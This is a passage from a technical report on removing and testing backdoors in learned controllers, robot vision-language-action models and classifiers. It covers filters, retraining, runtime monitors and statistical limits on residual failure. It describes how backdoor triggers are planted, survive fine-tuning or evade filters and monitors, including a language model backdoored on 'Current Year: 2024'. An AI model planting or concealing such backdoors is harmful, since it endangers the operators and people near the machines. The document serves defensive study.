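The procedure is the same for larger observations. The operator records clean observations in a trusted environment, computes their mean μ, and uses a singular value decomposition (a standard matrix calculation) to find the directions in which they vary most. The strongest d directions form the columns of a matrix U, and together they span the "safe subspace". In place of each observation s, the policy then receives

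ŝ = μ + U Uᵀ (s − μ)

If a trigger adds Δ to the observation, the filtered observation changes by U Uᵀ Δ, which is zero when Δ is at right angles to every direction in U.

The method comes with a guarantee, which Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, restate as follows:

V* − V ≤ L / (1 − γ)² · √(v_{d+1} + … + v_D) + ε

V* is the expected return of the best clean policy, and V is the expected return of the filtered policy under attack. L limits how fast the policy's output can change as its input changes. D is the total number of directions, and the v terms are the variances of the clean observations in the directions that the filter discards. ε is the error from estimating the directions with a finite sample. The guarantee assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, that triggered observations have a bounded average size, and that the supposedly clean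 recordings are clean.

Even where these assumptions hold, the bound is too loose for a safety case. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, the factor 1 / (1 − γ)² is 10,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if L times the square root is below 0.01. A policy that always takes its highest-scoring action jumps between actions at some point, so it has no finite L. The formula is more useful for showing where the method should work, which depends almost entirely on the assumption about the trigger.

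### Triggers that look like normal observations

Vyas and colleagues violated that assumption in the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock tiles out of a wall. Bharti and colleagues had used a white 3 by 3 pixel square in the corner of the screen as the trigger, and the filter removed it. Vyas and colleagues instead trained a policy with a single missing tile as the trigger. That gap can't arise under the game's rules, but tiles disappear throughout normal play, so the safe subspace has to include changes of this kind. After filtering, the missing tile was still visible and the policy still failed. Recording more clean observations did not help, and keeping more directions made at most a slight difference.

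The backdoor in the warehouse robot is an even clearer case, because its trigger is a position on the floor and the robot moves across the whole floor in normal work. A filter that kept every direction the robot needs for driving would also keep the trigger, and one that removed the trigger would leave the robot unable to find its charger. The same applies to the backdoored car whose trigger is a combination of two speeds and a gap.

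Uddin and colleagues measured how the filter fails as more of the trigger lies inside the safe subspace. They worked on Open RAN, a way of building mobile phone networks from different suppliers' parts, in which small control programs adjust the network every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Their policy received eight measurements, such as data rates, error rates and signal strength, over 20 time steps, for a total of 160 numbers. It chose whether to maintain or degrade the service. The filter kept 20 directions.

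For a trigger Δ, they computed

η = length of the part of Δ outside the safe subspace / length of Δ

They first cut each trigger down to the part outside, so that η was 1. The filter recovered all of the lost return against four kinds of attack, over 80 episodes each, which mostly confirms the algebra. In a second test, they used the whole trigger, which imitated poor reception by lowering the data rates and raising the error rates. The third column below follows from η by Pythagoras' theorem, because the parts inside and outside are at right angles.

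| Attack | η | Length of the part that gets through, relative to Δ | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | about 17% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | about 74% | 22% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | about 89% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | about 93% | 0% |

The SleeperNets figure is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 7.5%. The pattern is still clear, and the third column makes it less surprising. When the component of a trigger outside the safe subspace is two-thirds as long as the whole trigger, the component inside is still three-quarters as long as the whole. An operator can't calculate η for an unknown trigger, but can plant triggers in a copy of the policy and calculate η for those to learn which kinds the filter would miss.

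In the same study, recovery from the BadRL attack fell from 99.9% to zero when a tenth of the supposedly clean observations used to find the safe directions contained the trigger. The filter had learned to treat the trigger as normal. Operators run this risk if they take the recordings from a machine already in service, where an attacker may be active.

Another filter uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress clean observations and reconstruct them. It recovered 95–100% of the lost return against all four attacks, including those the linear filter missed. An autoencoder can learn that certain values never occur together, even though each is common by itself. It still couldn't protect the warehouse robot, because that robot's trigger is an ordinary observation.

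These recovery figures probably overstate how well both filters work. In this task, maintaining the service is always the right choice, so any filter that pushes the policy towards that choice gets a perfect score, even if it destroys most of the information in the observation. The measurements also came from recordings, so the policy's actions presumably had no effect on what it observed next. A filter that slightly distorts every observation could do more harm to a policy whose actions do affect its later observations.

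### Retraining against a trigger

Subspace sanitisation leaves the backdoor in the weights. Retraining is meant to remove it. For triggers made of an opponent's moves, the best-known retraining method is *PolicyCleanse*, which searches for moves that make the policy fail, as described in the section on detection. To repair the policy, it takes recordings of those failures and replaces each of the policy's actions with the one that would have earned the highest return from that moment on. It then trains the policy to copy a mixture of the corrected recordings and normal ones.

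The tests used simulated four-legged "ants" and humanoids in contests such as racing to opposite finish lines. In every game, the repaired agents' win rate was at least 3 percentage points higher than that of agents fine-tuned by an older method. The repair took about two hours per agent. Performance in the ants' race got worse once the training set contained more than 1,000 reconstructed triggers, while performance in the other games was best with about 1,500.

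BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) also reconstruct a trigger and then fine-tune the policy. *BehaviorGuard* compares them with ordinary retraining (the policy keeps learning from rewards), subspace sanitisation, and its own method, which corrects actions while the policy runs. Each cell below gives the result without the trigger, then with it, averaged over 1,000 rounds. The first three rows are scores in Atari games, and the last two are win percentages in contests between simulated bodies.

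| Game | No repair | Ordinary retraining | Subspace sanitisation | BIRD | SHINE | *BehaviorGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 / 33 | 435 / 309 | 212 / 221 | 478 / 404 | 506 / 571 | 465 / 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 / 114 | 762 / 752 | 282 / 429 | 626 / 653 | 880 / 952 | 775 / 783 |
| Pong | 16.9 / 2.1 | 7.1 / 3.0 | – | – | 18.2 / 17.9 | 18.5 / 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass (humanoids) | 49% / 18% | 37% / 28% | – | 44% / 44% | 48% / 47% | 51% / 48% |
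| Run to Goal (ants) | 50% / 19% | 49% / 37% | – | 44% / 42% | 51% / 45% | 49% / 50% |

Ordinary retraining was as inconsistent on control policies as fine-tuning was on image classifiers. It repaired the Space Invaders policy almost completely, but in Pong it left the backdoor working and reduced the policy's normal score by more than half. Methods that reconstruct the trigger worked better and more consistently, though they do worse when the trigger is hard to reconstruct. Against three more advanced types of attack, including triggers spread over several steps, BIRD recovered 64–82% of the lost performance and SHINE recovered 72–88%.

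Other researchers' results cast some doubt on this comparison. In the tests reported in *Plan2Cleanse*, subspace sanitisation scored 21.5 on Breakout with and without the trigger, close to the unrepaired policy's 22.9 without the trigger. In the table above, it halved the policy's normal score. The two teams set up the game differently, as the score scales show, and may also have kept different numbers of directions. The *Plan2Cleanse* team also tried to include SHINE, using its official code and emailed advice from its first author, but left it out because they could not reach the published performance. SHINE's strong figures here may therefore be hard for an operator to match.

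None of these figures is a residual failure rate. The contests come closest, because each one ends in a win or a loss. In You Shall Not Pass, the policy corrected by *BehaviorGuard* won 51.0% of rounds without the trigger and 47.8% with it. If each figure comes from 1,000 independent rounds, the gap of 3.2 points could be chance, but the trigger could also be making the policy lose 7 more rounds in every 100. In the earlier example, the limit for a rare accidental trigger was 1 failure in 5,000.

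### Correcting actions while the policy runs

An operator who can't retrain a policy, for example because the supplier delivers it as a sealed file, can monitor it in operation and intervene when something looks wrong. The backdoor stays in the weights, so the operator has to test the policy and its monitor together, and a software update that dropped the monitor would leave the system fully exposed to the backdoor again.

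Vyas and colleagues monitor the policy's internal activity. In a version of the grid game LavaWorld, again with a cross of lava squares as the trigger, they recorded the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and trained simple classifiers to flag anything unusual. The classifiers detected up to 92% of episodes with the trigger, with false alarms in 3% of the others. The method works on triggers that look normal in the image, because they still have to change the policy's internal activity. It requires access to the network's neurons, which a sealed file may not allow.

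If the warehouse robot performed at these rates, charged every four hours, and each trip to the charger counted as an episode, it would have a false alarm about every 133 hours. That is tolerable if the robot responds by stopping and calling someone. Missing 8% of triggers is a much bigger problem when the limit is 0.02%.

*BehaviorGuard* looks at the policy's output instead. At each step, it compares the probability pₖ that the policy gives to each action k with the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of that probability in clean runs:

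drift = ½ · Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

If a driving policy usually gives "gas" a probability of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and then gives it 0.9, that action alone contributes ½ · 3² = 4.5 to the drift. The method flags a step if its drift exceeds 95% of the values from clean runs. After five flagged steps in a row, it starts replacing the policy's action, with a probability of one half at each step. The replacement is the most common action at the same point in time in the clean runs.

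This restored the scores in the table and was much quicker than retraining. Preparing the monitor and playing 1,000 episodes took 35 minutes, compared with about 80 minutes for BIRD and almost seven hours for SHINE. The method also recovered at least 95% of the performance lost to the more advanced attacks.

It seems poorly suited to a vehicle, however. The replacement action depends on the time elapsed, not the current situation, so a car could receive the steering command that is typical twelve seconds into a drive, wherever it is. Emergency braking would also register as drift because it is rare in clean runs, and the monitor might then replace half of the braking commands with normal driving. The monitor also waits for five flagged steps, which takes about a second at 0.2 seconds per step, and the warehouse robot under the speed-up attack may have left the square by then. The drift score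 also needs a probability for every action, but that robot outputs two continuous wheel speeds. The paper lists continuous actions, changed conditions and attackers who deliberately keep the drift small as future work.

The replacement actions in *Plan2Cleanse* do depend on the situation. Before the policy goes into service, the method carries out the opponent search described in the section on detection. The search started from 500 random conditions, with up to 1,000 episodes for each, and found a working trigger from 99.7% of them for a humanoid and 94.6% for an ant. In a simulated phone network where the backdoor rarely responded to its trigger, the figure fell to 73.5%. (Random moves found a trigger for the ant 59% of the time, about as often as *PolicyCleanse* did, so the ant was an easy target.)

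During operation, the method checks whether the opponent's latest move resembles a known trigger. If so, it generates candidate actions by adding random noise to the policy's own action, simulates each for a few steps from the current state, and carries out the one with the highest estimated return. For the humanoid and the ant, each corrected action requires 500 simulations of four steps each, or 2,000 steps in total. In the phone network, 50 one-step simulations were enough, and a correction took about 26 milliseconds.

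With the trigger present, the backdoored humanoid won 34.7% of its contests. Retraining with *PolicyCleanse* raised this to 39.7%, and planning raised it to 53.3%. A clean humanoid won 47.0%, so the planner evidently improved the agent's play in general, and the win rate doesn't show how much of the backdoor's effect it removed. A fairer comparison would give the clean agent the same planner. The ant won 40.3% of its contests with retraining and 31.3% with planning. In Pong, planning raised the score with the trigger from 0.03 to 0.95, and in Breakout from 16.3 to 20.5. Without the trigger, the unrepaired policy scored 1.00 in Pong and 22.9 in Breakout, and adding the planner didn't change these scores because it never intervened.

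Planning works only if the trigger has already been found and the simulator is fast and accurate enough. The warehouse robot is easy to simulate because its motion follows from a few equations. But the candidate actions all lie near the backdoored one. In the stopping attack, the policy outputs zero at the charger, so the planner would choose among small random movements, and the robot would probably creep to the charger instead of driving there, which would still count as docking. An operator with a reliable fallback controller, such as the geometric one that the robot's network learned to copy, could add that controller's action to the candidates.

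### Buying a pretrained robot model

The studies above tested their repairs only on games, simulators and recorded network data, not on physical robots. The hardware results in this area concern attacks, and those most relevant to operators involve vision-language-action models. These are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and output a robot arm's movements. Few companies can train one from scratch, so most download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on their own demonstrations. They may naturally hope that fine-tuning also removes any backdoor.

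Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *Inject Once Survive Later* that fine-tuning on clean data may not remove a backdoor. They planted backdoors in pretrained models, using an everyday object such as a blue mug as the trigger, and then fine-tuned the models on clean demonstrations as a customer would. They compared their attack, INFUSE, with an earlier attack, BadVLA. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning.

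| Setting | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, simulated arm | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| SimplerEnv, simulated arm | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| Franka Research 3, real arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The success rate here is not the share of triggered trials that went the attacker's way. Zhou and colleagues calculate it from how often the robot completes its task, relative to a clean model:

ASR = (1 − backdoored success with trigger / clean success with trigger) × (backdoored success without trigger / clean success without trigger)

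The result can't exceed 100%. On the real-arm task of knocking over an object, the backdoored model succeeded in 8% of trials with the mug present and 44% without it, while the clean model succeeded in 45% and 46%, respectively. This gives (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or about 79%.

The formula makes the simulator and hardware results look more alike than they are. In LIBERO, the backdoored model completed 92–98% of its tasks without the trigger and at most 5.4% with it. The backdoor clearly survived fine-tuning on hardware, but on the real arm the model completed only 28% of tasks even without the trigger, and about 5% with it. The same caution applies to SimplerEnv, where the clean model completed fewer than a third of its attempts at three of the four tasks.

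For a buyer, the LIBERO result is the most worrying because the model is good enough to use. Without the trigger, the backdoored model completed 95.0% of tasks and the clean one 96.4%, so the buyer's own acceptance tests would not have exposed the backdoor. In the comparison with BadVLA, the same fine-tuning removed about two-thirds of one backdoor's effect and almost none of the other's. A buyer cannot know which kind a downloaded model contains, so fine-tuning should not count as a repair.

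Simple precautions did little to stop the attacks in these tests. Heavily compressing the camera images lowered the average attack success rate in LIBERO from 95.3% to 87.5%, and adding noise to the images instead lowered it to 91.5%. Resetting a fifth of the model's components left it at 90.4%.

A company that outsources fine-tuning faces a different attack. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker controls this stage and adds a small number of poisoned demonstrations. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, the robot carried out a complete task of the attacker's choosing in 78.2% of triggered trials, averaged over four models in LIBERO. One such task was fetching a cup when told to fetch a bowl. Normal success was 3 to 4 percentage points below published figures for clean models, which a customer could easily blame on the quality of the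 demonstrations. Huang and colleagues also report successful trials on a real robot.

Control of the training made a large difference. The strongest earlier attack, which trains on clean and poisoned demonstrations together in the usual way, achieved only about 15% at the same level of poisoning. A company that buys demonstrations but runs the training itself is therefore probably safer than one that buys the finished model. It can also have someone check the demonstrations against their instructions. That person has a good chance of noticing the poisoned ones, which keep the original instruction but show the robot doing something else. At 1% poisoning, a set of 500 would contain five of them.

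A company that has to start from somebody else's pretrained model can't inspect its training in this way, but it can record its fine-tuning demonstrations among mugs, tools, packaging and other objects that might turn up in the workplace. Demonstrations recorded on an empty table never contain the trigger, whereas some of these may pair it with correct actions, which was the most reliable repair for image classifiers. None of these studies tested this on a robot model, and it can work only if the company happens to include the object the attacker chose. The company could also fine-tune a second model, from an unrelated supplier, on the same demonstrations and run both in the same cluttered scenes. An object that makes one model fail repeatedly while the other keeps working is a good candidate for a trigger.

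## Measuring the failure that remains

Many of the repairs in the last two sections left failure rates of several per cent, which a few hundred trials can reveal. A better repair is harder to measure. A controller that fails in 1 of 5,000 triggered trials will probably complete a few hundred without failing, so the tester has to work out how much a run of successes proves.

### A test procedure

Before the first run, the tester should write down what counts as a trial, what counts as a failure, and which versions of the trigger the result is supposed to cover (the trigger family), because someone who has already seen the failures can usually find a definition that excludes them. For the warehouse robot, a trial could be one trip to the charging point, and the limits on docking time and speed suggested in the first section could determine whether it failed. If the trigger is a blue mug, the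 family might include mugs of several shades and sizes, anywhere on the bench that the camera can see.

The tester then randomly samples operating conditions, such as starting positions, loads and lighting, in the proportions the machine will meet in service. For each sample, the tester runs the machine twice, changing only whether the trigger is present. If the trigger is a place, as it is for the warehouse robot, the untriggered run can go to an identical charging point elsewhere on the floor.

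Suppose that in 1,000 such pairs the robot fails 20 times in both runs, 12 times only with the trigger and 3 times only without it (invented figures). All 32 triggered failures count against the limit, whatever their cause. The untriggered runs had 23 failures, so the trigger seems to account for about 9, which is the number to use when deciding whether to attempt more removal. A tester who has a clean controller should put it through the same runs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) does this for classifiers, measuring the backdoored and the clean model on the same triggered samples.

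It can be hard to judge whether a run failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, someone has to reconstruct from the logs what the car would otherwise have done to determine whether braking was necessary. A backdoor that causes needless emergency stops would raise the same problem. Salako and Muhammad also found that logs which record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For each failure, the tester should therefore record what the controller did, which version of the trigger was present, and the conditions.

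### How many trials a limit requires

If a controller fails in a share r of triggered trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The tester looks for the largest r that could still plausibly have produced a clean record, and "plausibly" conventionally means with a probability of at least 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small, gives n · r = ln 20 = 2.996, or

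upper limit on r ≈ 3 / n

The standard CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, of which 9,000 are outside the attacker's class. If a repaired classifier never gives the attacker's label on those 9,000 images with the trigger added, the upper bound on its ASR is 3 / 9,000, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. This is too high to show that the classifier meets the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a rare accidental trigger, which would require about 15,000 trials without a failure. Showing that it meets the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for hourly deliberate attempts would require about 150 million.

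When there are some failures, the tester looks for the r at which that many failures or fewer would occur with a probability of 5%. For two failures, with m = n · r, the equation is approximately

e⁻ᵐ · (1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05

and its solution is m = 6.30. Two failures in 1,000 trials therefore give an upper limit of 0.63%, about three times the observed rate of 0.2%.

| Failures seen | Upper limit on r | Trials needed to show r ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
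|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / n | 15,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 / n | 23,700 |
| 2 | 6.30 / n | 31,500 |
| 3 | 7.75 / n | 38,800 |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a controller worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It doesn't mean that this controller has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

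The test also often rejects controllers that meet the limit. A controller with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁴, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it needs a rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁶, 28 times lower than the limit. An operator who can run more trials should do so and allow a few failures, so that one unlucky trial doesn't cause a sound repair to be rejected.

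The number of trials must be planned before testing starts. Suppose a tester aims for 15,000 clean trials, sees one failure and continues to 23,700 in the hope of seeing no more. A controller exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the first stage and a further 2.6% chance of passing through the extension, so the chance of wrongly accepting it is 7.6%. Changing the controller after a failure and still counting the earlier successes would be worse, because a different network produced them.

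*WM-Cov* (2026), a method for testing driving software in learned simulators, allows a campaign to stop when recent runs add little coverage, reveal few new kinds of failure and leave a narrow uncertainty interval around the failure rate. The simulator must also produce few artefacts. These are sensible signs that more runs would teach the tester little, but a controller that fails in 5% of runs can satisfy all of them. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) ties the stopping rule to the residual risk that assessors will accept, which is closer to what an operator approving a repair needs.

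### What the trials cover

The upper limit applies only to the triggers and conditions that the tester sampled. For example, *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) describes an attack in which a generator makes a different trigger for every image. The attack succeeded almost 100% of the time when each image carried its own trigger, but when images carried triggers made for other images, the classifiers still labeled 88–97% of them correctly. A tester who copied the pattern from one captured image onto 9,000 others would conclude that the backdoor hardly worked.

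The success rate of a backdoor attack also depends on which physical object serves as the trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), it ranged from 58% to 100% on one type of face recogniser, so a rate measured with one object is a poor guide to the rate with another. Abad and colleagues, who surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences, criticise the field for relying on fixed triggers and leaving out attackers who adapt to the defence.

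Even within the chosen family, the limit applies only to the average failure rate. If the repaired robot still fails for every approach within some narrow range of angles, and this range makes up 1 in 100,000 of the sampled conditions, 15,000 trials have only a 14% chance of hitting it. This hardly matters for an accidental trigger, but an attacker can seek out the weak angle. The tester can report limits for separate groups of conditions, but each group then needs its own trials. If the 15,000 trials are divided equally among ten ranges of angle, the limit for each range rises to 3 / 1,500, or 0.2%, even with no failures.

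The sampled conditions may also differ from those in service. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) measures this difference with quantities such as the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of conditions. If the distance is 0.01, up to 1% of real encounters could be of a kind the tests never included. In the worst case, the controller passes every test but fails in all of these encounters, so its real failure rate is fifty times the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

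Similar trials provide less evidence than independent ones. Running a deterministic simulator 15,000 times from the same starting point amounts to one trial. Frames from the same video have nearly the same problem. If 9,000 frames come from 90 drives, and the controller tends to be right or wrong for a whole drive, the sample is closer to 90 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3.3% instead of 0.033%.

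Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this with one extra number, the probability q that a failure is followed by another failure. Independent trials have q = r. If failures come in bursts, q is larger, and the average burst contains 1 / (1 − q) failures. When r is small, their formula for the chance of seeing no failures simplifies to about (1 − (1 − q) · r)ⁿ, so the zero-failure rule becomes

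upper limit on r ≈ 3 / (n · (1 − q))

With q = 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average, and 15,000 trials provide only as much information as 1,500 independent ones. Controllers are prone to such bursts because their inputs change gradually. A car that enters a situation it handles badly usually stays in it for many steps.

The tester seldom knows q, and Salako and Zhao show that this uncertainty can make a long run of successes lower confidence in a system. In one example, an assessor starts out 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Successful trials raise the assessor's confidence at first, but if there is any suspicion that outcomes are positively correlated, a long enough series lowers it again. After millions of demands, even a system that met the stricter target should have failed at some point,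 so it becomes more likely that the test keeps presenting the same easy case or overlooks failures.

If the system might have no fault, as a controller might after a complete removal, confidence levels off instead of falling. With a 70% prior belief in perfection and a 10% suspicion of correlated trials (an invented figure), confidence never rises above about 87.5%, however long the test runs. A simple way to reduce the suspicion is to run the same test on the unrepaired controller. If it doesn't fail nearly every time, something is wrong with the triggers or the way the tester detects failures.

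### Wrong steps and failed runs

A controller makes many decisions in each run, so a failure rate per decision can look much smaller than the rate per run. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the conversion for a program that receives K inputs per unit of time and fails on each with a constant, independent probability p:

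probability of at least one failure in time t = 1 − (1 − p)^(K·t)

Suppose a trigger stays in view for five seconds and the controller makes 20 decisions per second, or 100 in total. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong action is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep this chance below 2 × 10⁻⁴, the error rate per decision would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

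The 63% figure assumes that errors are independent, which they rarely are in a closed loop. With the same error rate of 1% per decision, the share of encounters containing a wrong action can be anywhere from 1%, if every decision in those encounters is wrong, to 100%, if each encounter contains exactly one wrong decision.

A single wrong action may also do no harm if the next one corrects it, whereas a hundred in a row can take a car off the road. So the evenly spread errors, which affect every encounter, might cause no accidents, while the concentrated ones might cause an accident in 1% of encounters. The tester should therefore measure the residual failure rate as the share of whole runs that end in failure. Rates per decision are still useful for diagnosing those failures.

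Counting runs instead of decisions also avoids overstating the number of trials. If 100 runs of 100 decisions each all end without failure, the upper limit on the failure rate per run is 3%. Using the 10,000 decisions as the number of trials would give 3 / 10,000, which is a hundred times too low.

### When the attack fails and the task fails too

A fall in ASR means the controller less often does what the attacker wanted. It may still do the wrong thing, as the classifier repaired with FIP often did on inputs with the SIG trigger.

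The problem is easy to see in language models because anyone can read their answers. A researcher trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, to answer any request containing the words "Current Year: 2024" with one fixed sentence of refusal, then tried two published repairs. The first switches off the attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in the backdoor. With 32 heads switched off, Llama's ASR on new requests fell from almost 100% to 65%. But that figure counted only answers with the exact sentence, and many of the others began "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". When all refusals were counted, the rate was still about 99%.

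The second repair subtracts a "backdoor vector" from the model's internal activity at a chosen layer. At layer 20 it brought Llama's ASR below 5%, the lowest of any layer, but nearly 70% of the answers were a slightly shorter refusal. Repairing at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers, so choosing the layer by ASR would have led to a much worse repair.

To measure recovery directly, the researcher compared the share of good answers with what the model should have achieved without the backdoor's influence:

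lost performance = 1 − (good answers after repair / good answers expected)

At its best layer, Llama gave good answers to 30.5% of triggered requests. The expected rate was 65.6%, so it had still lost 54% of its performance. Qwen had lost 72%. An automatic judge sorted the answers into good and bad, and it was right in about 95% of a sample the researcher checked by hand. The judge's error rate is much too small to explain the gap.

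The warehouse robot could pass an ASR test in the same way. Suppose the tester counts an attack as successful only when the robot stops completely inside the square around the charger. After a repair, 2 of 100 trips end like that, 60 end with the robot docked, and in the other 38 it creeps, circles or halts just outside the square. The ASR is 2%, but 40% of the trips have failed. If a clean controller docks on 99% of trips, the repaired one has lost 1 − 60/99, or 39%, of its performance.

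In a classifier benchmark, Wu and colleagues report a counterpart to this measure called "robust accuracy", the share of triggered images that receive their original, correct label. They combine its improvement with any loss of clean accuracy in a single recovery score. When approving a controller, it is better to keep the figures separate, since a gain in one could hide an unacceptable result in the other. A controller also has no single correct action to recover, because a robot can reach its charger safely by many slightly different paths. The tester should therefore judge recovery by whether the run meets the task's requirements, including those on speed and distance, rather than by how closely each action matches a clean controller's.

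### What testing cannot reach

The zero-failure rule also applies to a failure rate per hour, with hours in place of trials. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand vehicles driving day and night would need about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reached the same conclusion by asking how long testers would have to wait for a single failure. If a system may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, the average wait is more than a million years, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

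t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a thousand hours without failure, there is therefore an even chance of a thousand more. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that the harm a bad fix can do has no upper bound, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards. This applies directly to a controller whose weights a repairer has just changed. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing to validate SIL 4 software, but elsewhere notes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

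A known trigger is easier to test because testers don't have to wait for it. Butler and Finelli note that testing takes less time when a system rarely receives inputs but testers can supply them quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, their million years fall to 16 days for a system with one input a month. They set this aside because flight controllers receive ten or more inputs per second, but a trigger that appears once in 10,000 hours is a rare input. Waiting for 15,000 natural encounters would take 150 million hours, whereas staging one every minute would take 250 hours. The shortcut doesn't help with ordinary driving or unknown triggers.

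Another reply is that testers rarely start from complete ignorance. Zhao and colleagues ask how many miles self-driving cars must cover without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The zero-failure rule gives 275 million miles. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the cars meet a design target a hundred times stricter, and assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with it. For a clean record, the resulting confidence that the failure rate is below p is

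θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

where θ is the prior confidence that the rate is no higher than the design target ε. With θ = 0.9 the cars need 69 million miles, and with θ = 0.1 they need 476 million, which is more than the simple rule requires.

The same formula, with a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a design target of 2 × 10⁻⁶, gives about 3,800 triggered trials for θ = 0.9 and 26,000 for θ = 0.1. Using the smaller number requires a justification for the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, separate from the learned parts, that engineers can verify by conventional means. Given the residuals in the last two sections, there is no comparable basis for believing that fine-tuning has reduced a backdoor to two failures in a million. For the repaired network alone, the lower prior seems closer to the truth, and using prior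 evidence then makes the test longer.

Evidence from before a change counts for less after it. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose version A has driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that version B is no worse, they find that B needs another 19 million. At 80% sure, B needs about 170 million, mainly because the assessor has no direct reason to believe that B meets the strict design target. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged car that moves to conditions believed to be no worse. In their example, 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions replace only about 120 in the new ones. They leave changes to the system itself, which would include a repair, to future work.

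Simulation can supply far more trials than a test track. A computer could probably run a network as small as the warehouse robot's through 150 million simulated docking trips within a day. Testers can also use importance sampling, which presents dangerous conditions more often than they occur in service and gives each resulting failure a smaller weight. If a steep approach makes up 1% of real trips and half of the simulated ones, each failure there counts as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. This greatly reduces the number of trials needed when testers know where failures are likely. They often don't know this for a residual backdoor, and each trial on a steep approach leaves one fewer for the other 99% of trips. If half of 15,000 trials go to steep approaches and none fails anywhere, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice as high as with ordinary sampling.

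A very large number of simulated trials also doesn't settle how the real machine behaves. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but say that doubts about the test equipment and about how testers recognise failures then become more important. The simulator for the warehouse robot, for example, models only its motion, with no wheel slip, sensor noise or delay. An operator can check it by repeating some simulated trips with the real robot. At one a minute, 3,000 trips take 50 hours, and if every outcome matches, the upper limit on the share of trips where robot and simulator disagree is 0.1%. That is still five times the failure rate allowed for the rare accidental trigger, and 50,000 times the rate allowed for hourly deliberate attempts.

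## Testing whether a removed backdoor can return

A repaired controller can complete 15,000 triggered trials without a failure and still contain a latent backdoor. To find it, the tester has to perturb the network or examine its internals. The experiments below used image classifiers and models that describe pictures, so their figures do not apply directly to controllers, but most of the procedures do.

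### The retuning test

In a retuning test, the tester briefly trains a copy of the repaired model on data that include a few triggered examples with the attacker's label, then measures the attack success rate (ASR) again. Those few examples may bring the backdoor back if the repair only suppressed it, whereas the copy has to learn it from scratch if the repair erased it.

Min and colleagues retuned their CIFAR-10 models for five passes over 1,000 images. These included five triggered images for the attack with a small checkered patch, one for the attack with a faint noise pattern over the whole image, two for a clean-label attack, and ten for SSBA, whose invisible pattern differs from image to image. The remaining images were clean and kept accuracy from falling.

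The number of triggered images has to be this small because any model would learn the backdoor from a larger number. Ten patched images instead of five would have raised a clean model's ASR considerably, and the tester could then no longer distinguish an old backdoor from a new one. Even the single noise image raised a clean model's ASR from 0.9% to 8.1%. The right number therefore has to be set separately for each trigger, and the tester can find it by retuning clean models first.

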